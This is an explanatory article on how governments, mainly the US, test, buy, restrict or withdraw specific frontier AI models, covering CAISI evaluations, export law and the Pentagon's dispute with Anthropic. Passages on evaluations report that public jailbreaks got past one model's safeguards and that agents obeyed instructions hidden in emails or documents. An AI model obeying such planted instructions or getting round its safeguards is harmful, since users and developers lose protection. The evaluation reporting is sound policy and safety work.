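# How governments deal with AI developers over a specific powerful model, before and after its release

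## What a government can do about a powerful model, and who decides

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and since 2023 governments have increasingly dealt with those companies over particular models as well as over AI in general. Officials have tested models before public release, asked companies to delay a launch, bought models, refused to buy them, and in June 2026 forced two models offline. Most of this happened in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Congress has passed no law on when a company may release a model, so American officials have had to rely on requests, contracts and statutes written for other purposes.

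### Frontier models and how they reach their users

An AI model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of ability at the time, so which models qualify changes as new ones are released. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also build frontier models, as do DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China.

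Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run a private copy. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Others keep them on their own servers, or a cloud company's, and sell hosted access. Customers send requests over the internet and get answers back, but, as *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out, the weights stay on the servers. A company that hosts its model can switch it off within hours, turn away certain customers or change what the model will answer. Once a company has published the weights, it can do none of this to the copies, so it is too late for a government to object.

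Hosting also lets a developer add safeguards, meaning training, filters and monitoring that stop the model from helping with dangerous tasks. One common filter is a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous-looking requests and answers. Classifiers can work very well against an attack the developer already knows. One that Anthropic added in the summer of 2026 blocked a particular technique in over 99% of cases, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane.

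Jailbreaks are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It aims to keep them narrow or hard to find, and to catch the rest by monitoring, for which it stores customers' data for 30 days. If Anthropic is right, nearly every model has a jailbreak, so it is more useful for officials to ask how much a jailbreak unlocks and whether other models offer the same thing anyway, though those questions are much harder to settle.

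A company that hosts its model can also release it to some customers and not others. This matters most for models that are good at finding software flaws, since criminals can exploit the same flaws that engineers want to repair. Releasing such a model first to trusted partners, which are selected organisations such as software makers or power grid operators, gives them time to make repairs before attackers have a comparable tool. The drawback is that somebody has to pick the partners. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that counts the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. No public rule would prevent this, though nobody has alleged that it has happened.

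### From a request to an order

A government has roughly eight things it can do about a model that worries it, or that it wants. From the lightest to the heaviest, they are:

| Action | What it rests on | American example |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for information | Consent, or law where the government demands it | Reporting duty of 2023 to 2025 |
| Test the model | Consent | Agreements with five developers |
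| Seek early access for the state's own use | Consent, helped by the state's weight as a customer | Presidential memorandum of June 2026 |
| Ask for a delay or a limited release | Consent | OpenAI's GPT-5.6, June 2026 |
| Negotiate commitments | Consent | Promises of July 2023, accord of September 2026 |
| Exclude the company from procurement | Power as a customer, sometimes with a statute behind it | The Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026 |
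| Require a licence | Law | None for releasing a model; licences exist for exports |
| Order withdrawal | Law | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |

US government testers see unreleased models because the developers let them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. One weakness is that a developer can refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the government may define too narrowly which models it wants to see, or get too little time with them. Companies that take part get closer security cooperation with the agencies, but also face more probing questions about how they built the model.

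A developer's consent may also not be entirely free. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's models offline. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group, argues that the American system is voluntary "in name only". OpenAI might well have agreed anyway, but a request is harder to refuse when the government has just taken much stronger action against a competitor.

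A government can set conditions for the AI companies it buys from. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, is the best guide to this power and to the government's legal powers. The US president can set government-wide purchasing policy so long as it has a "reasonably close nexus" to economical and efficient procurement. Courts apply that test leniently, so a rule requiring AI contractors to meet safety conditions would probably survive a legal challenge. A company could avoid the rule by giving up federal business, unless the contracts also barred other contractors from dealing with companies that refused the conditions.

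So far the Pentagon has used its buying power to press a developer to loosen its restrictions. Early in 2026 it threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security, unless the company dropped its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the threat an overreach.

The Pentagon's other threat was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives the president broad powers over industry for the national defence. Section 705 lets the government demand information. Title I lets it require companies to fill its contracts first and, on paper, allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as the president thinks necessary. This could let the government demand early access to a model instead of requesting it. Presidents have been wary of using the allocation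 power. It has barely been used since the Korean War, according to an Institute for Law & AI commentary on the Pentagon dispute. Section 708 shields companies from antitrust suits when they act under a voluntary agreement that the president has approved, so rival developers could lawfully agree on common safety standards or even on a pause.

Export law has proved more powerful. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, can send a company an "is informed" letter telling it that it now needs a licence for a specified export. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. BIS used one in August 2022 to restrict Nvidia's sales of certain chips to China and Russia. Even showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Rozenshtein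 thinks export law was most likely the basis for the June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the first use of export controls on access to an AI model. If so, the heaviest American action to date was formally a licence requirement, and the withdrawal followed because Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones.

Export law has a large gap, though, because it generally does not cover software that anyone may freely download. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption code because the rules restrained free speech. Whether model weights deserve the same protection is unsettled. The 2024 memorandum suggests they probably do not, because weights tell a computer what to do and no human can read them.

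The president can also regulate transactions with foreigners under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act after declaring an emergency with foreign origins, but the Act exempts "informational materials" and it is unclear whether model weights qualify. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and has reached settlements that required companies to delete models developed from illegally collected data. The memorandum concluded that existing law, even with all these powers combined, could not support a full licensing system.

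### Who decides

No single office in the United States decides what happens to a model. Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2 June 2026) set up a voluntary review and divided the work among several offices.

The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". It is the signals-intelligence agency inside the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department since September 2025. The department itself is mainly a customer, and a very large one. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian government networks and can issue binding directives to the agencies that run them. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse where government and industry share information about software flaws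 found by AI and coordinate the repairs. It also designs the review with the NSA and CISA.

Two White House offices advise on these matters: the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), under Sean Cairncross, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), under Michael Kratsios. No statute lets either office give orders to an AI company, so their influence comes from being close to the president.

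The order gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role in the review. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Commerce has in practice been running it, and by October 2026 had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Commerce also has powers at both ends of the range, from BIS, which can stop an export overnight, to its testing centre, which can measure what a model does but cannot order anything. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and took a third name, which includes "Super Intelligence", in autumn 2026. CAISI is still the most convenient name for it.

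Control of CAISI has been shifting to the White House. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross in the spring to co-manage it, and by October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce. In November, the Associated Press found that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), added that the centre had no permanent leader at the time and had stopped publishing its research. Moving the testers closer to the people who make the decisions may well speed things up, but it also makes it harder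 for outsiders to tell technical findings from political ones.

A task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", has sat above the agencies since October 2026. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the FTC were to head it. Curi names Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director, as a co-chair. Its members disagree about oversight. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, while the investor David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael worry more about slowing the companies down.

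Abroad, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models with the developers' agreement, and was among those that tested Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, requires companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer many generative AI services to the public.

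### Promises, a reporting duty, and its repeal

The United States began with voluntary commitments, which the Biden administration announced in July 2023. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the first seven companies to make them: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, signed in September. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, to protect unreleased weights from theft, and to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. CNAS (2023), a security policy think tank, pointed out that the promises about particular systems covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. The commitments carried no penalties, and the White House called them a "bridge to government action".

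On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Using the Defense Production Act, he told the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, who held the weights and how they guarded them, and the results of tests in which experts tried to draw out dangerous behaviour. Until Commerce set a better threshold, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, such as single multiplications. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>. Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second had to report those as well. A cluster of that size, at full capacity, would take a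 little under twelve days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

The order only required companies to report, so a company could send Commerce an alarming test result and release the model the next morning without violating it. Even so, Republican politicians and some industry groups doubted that the order was legal, arguing that the Defense Production Act exists to promote production, not restrict it. The 2024 memorandum called that argument weak, but conceded that officials had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of defence industries and that an open-ended reporting duty in peacetime was unusual. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before any court had to decide whether it was legal. The testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived in renegotiated form because they had never depended on the order.

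When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new model Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities, no statute defined a dangerous model, specified who had to prove the danger, limited how long a company could be made to wait, or gave it a way to appeal. Executive Order 14409 did none of this, and it expressly ruled out interpreting its review as a licensing requirement. Officials could ask a company to cooperate or, if it refused, use powers designed for microchips and wartime factories, but they had few options between the two. Even on the day it took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

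## Testing by agreement: the US government's evaluation centre

CAISI has no legal right to see an unreleased model, so it relies on agreements with five developers for access. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards and does not regulate companies.

### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

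OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, in August 2024. Each company's memorandum of understanding set out how the centre would receive major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In return, the centre planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that such memoranda are not legally binding.

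The Trump administration kept this arrangement, although Axios had reported early in the president's term that the centre would probably shift from AI safety to speeding up AI. The Commerce Department renegotiated the two existing agreements to match the secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, and on 5 May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

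Six days later the announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. The link first led to an error page and later to CAISI's site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Commerce gave no explanation, and the testing continued.

### One evaluation, step by step

The fullest public account of the process is the joint technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) on o1, a model that OpenAI released on 5 December 2024. US AISI was CAISI's original name.

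The developer first gives the testers access to a version of the model for a limited period. It does not have to hand over the weights. In its 2026 work, CAISI accessed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, much as a paying customer would. The version of o1 that the testers received lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release.

If a model refuses to write an attack program, testers learn that a safeguard worked once, but not whether the model could have written the program. The government wants to know what the model can do without safeguards, because somebody may later find a jailbreak, or steal the weights and run the model without its filters. Developers therefore often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST. System-level safeguards, such as classifiers, operate outside the model, while model-level safeguards are the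 refusals it learned in training. A developer can switch off the system-level safeguards fairly easily, but a tester with only ordinary hosted access cannot.

Staff then do a trial run on a small set of practice tasks. They read the results, fix whatever is getting in the model's way, run the full set of tests, fix the remaining problems and run everything again. The early o1 often made mistakes in calling software tools and formatting its answers, and a tester who ignored these mistakes would have underestimated its abilities.

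For hacking and programming tasks, the testers run the model as an agent, which acts in a series of steps. A program sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model replies with a command, and the program runs it on an isolated virtual computer and sends the output back to the model. In the American hacking test, o1 had ten attempts at each of 40 puzzles, with up to 100 messages per attempt. A puzzle counted as solved in the main score if any of the ten attempts succeeded. This is a sensible way to measure a possible attacker, who can usually tell whether a break-in has worked and try again if it hasn't.

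Experts from the NSA and CISA then read records of the attempts and judged how realistic the puzzles were. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. An interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce now regularly gives this kind of feedback.

The o1 evaluation covered hacking, biology, and software and AI development. It included the last of these because a model that speeds up AI research could help build stronger models. OpenAI says CAISI's later work on its models has covered cyber, chemical-biological and other national-security subjects. The 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified environments. NIST does not explain what this adds, but classified testing probably lets weapons scientists and government hackers compare a model's answers with secret knowledge that they could not type into a commercial service.

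The developer receives the findings before release, and officials elsewhere in government may have taken part in the tests. The tests have no pass mark, and the o1 report warned readers not to treat its results as a sign that the model was safe or suitable for release. If the centre is concerned by the findings, it can urge the developer to fix the problem and alert officials who have stronger powers, but it cannot delay the launch. The testing can still do some good. OpenAI says its voluntary work with government testers led to stronger safeguards against biological misuse and quick repairs to security flaws in its products.

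### What the first tests found

The centre's first two published tests of this kind were of o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both are old models now, far weaker than those of 2026. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* compared each with the best of several models already on the market:

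| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking puzzles (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the machine-learning row, a score of 100% means the greatest improvement humans had achieved. The other rows show the share of tasks solved.

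Neither model was a major advance. The most notable result was that o1 solved three cryptography puzzles that no comparison model had solved. The upgraded Sonnet mostly did much worse than human experts on biology questions, but it sometimes beat them when it had specialised software. When the testers tried to break Sonnet's safeguards, publicly available jailbreaks worked in most cases, and the British team found that it could get past the safeguards routinely. Anthropic knew about these weaknesses when it launched the model, and the results were made public four weeks later.

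These figures are approximate. Small differences fall within the margin of error, and the testers spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so a determined user could probably have got more out of either model. The official accounts of the o1 test also give different scores for the model on a set of apprentice-level hacking tasks in the British test, 36% in the summary and 46% in the technical report. o1 matched the best older model if the higher score is correct, and did worse if the lower one is.

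### A 2026 evaluation with American models in it

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, is the centre's most informative report of that year. It evaluates a model whose weights the Beijing company Z.ai had released on 16 June. CAISI also ran three American models through the same tests with their system-level safeguards off, so the report shows what cooperation from developers makes possible.

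The most revealing test was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The model gets a flawed copy of the engine and the patch that fixed the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Scores rise in stages, from crashing the engine to running any code the attacker chooses. The other tests included CTF-Archive, a set of difficult hacking puzzles, and PortBench, in which the model rewrites a software tool in another programming language.

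| Test (percentage score) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

All four models scored between 95% and 100% on three school mathematics tests, but Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. A government worried about hacking therefore learns very little from a model's general reputation for cleverness.

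CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, so the answers cannot have leaked into a model's training data. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of two recent Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

CAISI tested safeguards separately, this time with the American models' public protections switched on. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused to build working attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks whose wording did not indicate criminal intent. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. Anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals, so these results show only how much misuse is possible through clever wording.

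### Testing without the developer's help

CAISI needed no agreement with Z.ai to test GLM-5.2, because it could download the model and run it on servers it rented. The advantages of testing this way are that the developer cannot choose the version, watch the tests or end them after a week. But the centre can start only once the weights are public, and by then nobody can recall them.

The AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study Chinese models and publish its findings. In September 2025 the centre compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, as described in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model solved over 20% more hacking and software tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and the gap on security was larger. Attackers can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the emails or documents it reads, and agents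 built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey such instructions as agents built on the American models. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The centre also measured censorship. In a test of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, CAISI found that answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points in its question set, compared with 7% for answers in English.

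Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". The politics do not make the measurements wrong, but they are a reason to check whether the method can produce an unwelcome answer, as it did in May 2026. The earlier report had found a comparable American model 35% cheaper to use than DeepSeek's best, whereas CAISI (2026) found the new DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American rival on five of seven benchmarks.

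CAISI also used that evaluation to try to estimate how far China was behind. It borrowed a method from school examinations, item response theory, which estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is 1/(1 + e<sup>−(θ−δ)</sup>), so a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI converts ability into points, and each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on the same task are about 14 times those of V4 Pro. V4 Pro's score was close to that of GPT-5, an American model about eight months older, so CAISI put the lag at eight months.

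DeepSeek's own benchmark results suggested a lag of about two months. In its technical paper, the company acknowledged a lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. CAISI fixed its list in advance and included tests that no developer could have practised on, which makes its estimate more believable. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out having set the model up badly. CAISI's eight-month figure is an average over hacking, programming, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and the lag in any one of them may be quite different.

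Kimi K3 was harder to examine. Moonshot AI released it as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out between the two dates. Because of how the model was hosted, the testers could run only a few hacking tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. K3 scored 32% on that test, ahead of GLM-5.2, but never reached the last stage, running arbitrary code, which the best models reached for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

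The two institutes also tested K3, which anyone can download, on a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. On average K3 reached step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and contained a planted attack route, so the testers concluded only that K3 could attack small, poorly defended systems by itself once someone had given it access.

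Without the cooperation of Chinese developers, CAISI cannot test their unreleased models. It also chose not to query Z.ai's and DeepSeek's own online services, and warned that tests there might give different results, especially on safeguards. Its figures therefore describe what someone with a private copy of a model could do, and provide little information about the filters that those companies' ordinary customers encounter.

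### Little money and no veto

CAISI has capable staff, but few of them, and little money. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to the Associated Press report that ABC News carried. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the online AI publication Transformer, also counted half of a $10 million federal loan as CAISI funding. It found that UK AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

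The difference may show in the system cards that developers publish to describe the tests on a new model. Transformer pointed out that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. This is weak evidence, since developers choose what goes into a system card and some of CAISI's findings may be classified.

Testers also have little time. The o1 testers admitted that users would probably find ways to improve the model's performance that the tests had missed, and asked for longer tests with more resources. More money would help with that, but it would not oblige anyone to act on the findings. In June 2026 CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced it offline, but Transformer found that the centre had little influence on that decision or on the delay to GPT-5.6. Officials and business leaders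 with access to the president had more influence.

The centre's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. Transformer attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been acting head since.

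### Silence, a new name and the question of independence

In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out Executive Order 14409, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order set up a classified process for measuring hacking ability. Some secrecy may be justified, because a detailed public account of what an American model can break into could help criminals. But if the government restricts a model because it is dangerous, outsiders cannot check that claim against the tests.

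Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June asking them to let CAISI publish where possible. He argued that published findings help other researchers and steer American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. The pause was partial, since the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 appeared in July, but neither included a censorship test. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick to explain the blocked reports and say whether CAISI would test for propaganda again.

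The centre's new name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. The centre stayed in the Commerce Department. The planned move of three senior officials to the White House mattered more than the new name, because they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to the account that Reuters relayed.

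Two former officials told the Associated Press that other staff were reporting informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or bury findings, including those on biological weapons, to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy. Others thought a centre close to the president might get more attention and perhaps more money.

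The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre. It said that Trump had formally established the Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers and would ensure continued American leadership. The earlier explanation for the October plan, poor coordination with Commerce, is a reasonable answer to a complaint about delay but does not address the fear of interference. The Associated Press report describes what critics think could happen and gives no example of an altered finding. An outsider would have trouble spotting one because the centre no longer publishes its research.

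The centre has never had much formal independence. No statute sets out its duties, so an administration can rename it, replace its director or stop its reports without asking Congress. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that a House committee took up in June 2026, would write the centre's present work into law and raise its funding to $20 million. It would also require a study of whether the centre needs more authority and should leave NIST. Even if the bill passed, developers could decline to hand over a model.

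## The government as customer: the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Unlike CAISI, the Pentagon can pressure a developer as a customer, and in early 2026 it did so with Anthropic. After a dispute over contract terms, the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. No American company had received that label before, according to Quartz (2026).

### A contract with two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic later gained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to build AI into the department's work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts, gives the fullest account of what followed.

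The department used Claude Gov, a version for national security users, on looser terms than ordinary customers get. It could use the model for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

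In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each exception. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. A better model might one day remove that objection. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law does not address. If he is right, a promise to stay within the law protects Americans less than it seems to, because a clause allowing all lawful uses would permit much of the surveillance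 that worried him.

Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The emails stayed polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. But another official told Axios that the administration would make Anthropic "pay a price", according to Scientific American.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable, and gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February in a statement that pointed out that Anthropic's contracts with the department had never included either use.

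### Two posts, then the paperwork

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as answering customers' emails.

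Civilian agencies began complying that day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's shared purchasing, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform. The Treasury followed on Monday. The National Nuclear Security Administration sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

The Pentagon produced its formal reasons only afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on 2 March, Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received two letters on 4 March. The next day the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and told them to write the ban into contractors' agreements.

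### What the two statutes allow

Hegseth relied on a different statute in each letter. The older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that foreign components had left military networks open to attack. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from purchases for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command of forces or weapons. He must find a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. The procedure has three main steps:

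1. The secretary consults procurement officials. Under the department's own rules, they must work from a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence.
2. He determines in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.
3. He notifies committees of Congress and explains which milder measures he considered and why they would not do.

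The other statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition of a supply-chain risk refers to "any person", while section 3252 refers to an adversary, and it covers information technology more generally. *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, calls this the broader of the two designations. A company has to challenge a section 4713 designation directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, while Anthropic could contest the section 3252 designation in an ordinary trial court.

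Neither statute supports everything that Trump and Hegseth announced:

| Measure | Legal basis | Whom it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | None cited | Every federal agency |
| Hegseth's ban on commerce | None | Every company dealing with the military, in all its business |
| Designation under section 3252 | Statute of 2010 | The Pentagon's national security systems and contractors' work on them |
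| Designation under section 4713 | Statute of 2018 | The Pentagon and contractors' work for it |

Willkie Farr & Gallagher told clients in March that Hegseth's ban on all commerce with Anthropic went beyond section 3252 (*Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"*, 2026). The government later conceded in court that the ban had no statutory basis. The remaining, much narrower restriction stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, as MeriTalk, a government technology news site, explained in April. Contractors may still use Claude for other customers.

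### A veto or a punishment

Hegseth argued that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the military fights, within the law, and that no supplier should hold a veto. The argument is serious because Congress and the courts can hold a secretary of war to account, while nobody elected Amodei. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank friendly to the president, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that commanders face uncertainty when the supplier of a vital AI system reserves control over lawful uses of it. Thayer also filed the only outside brief supporting the department in the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic's supporters there included 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services and a group of Catholic theologians.

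Michael gave two examples of the problem. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. If that is accurate, it would be a poor arrangement during a battle. He also said that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software contractor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

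Anthropic agreed that operational decisions belong to the military. It later said that its exceptions limited broad areas of use and gave it no part in particular operations. It also did not dispute that the department could buy from someone else. It objected to a label "historically reserved for US adversaries", a phrase quoted in the law firm Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026).

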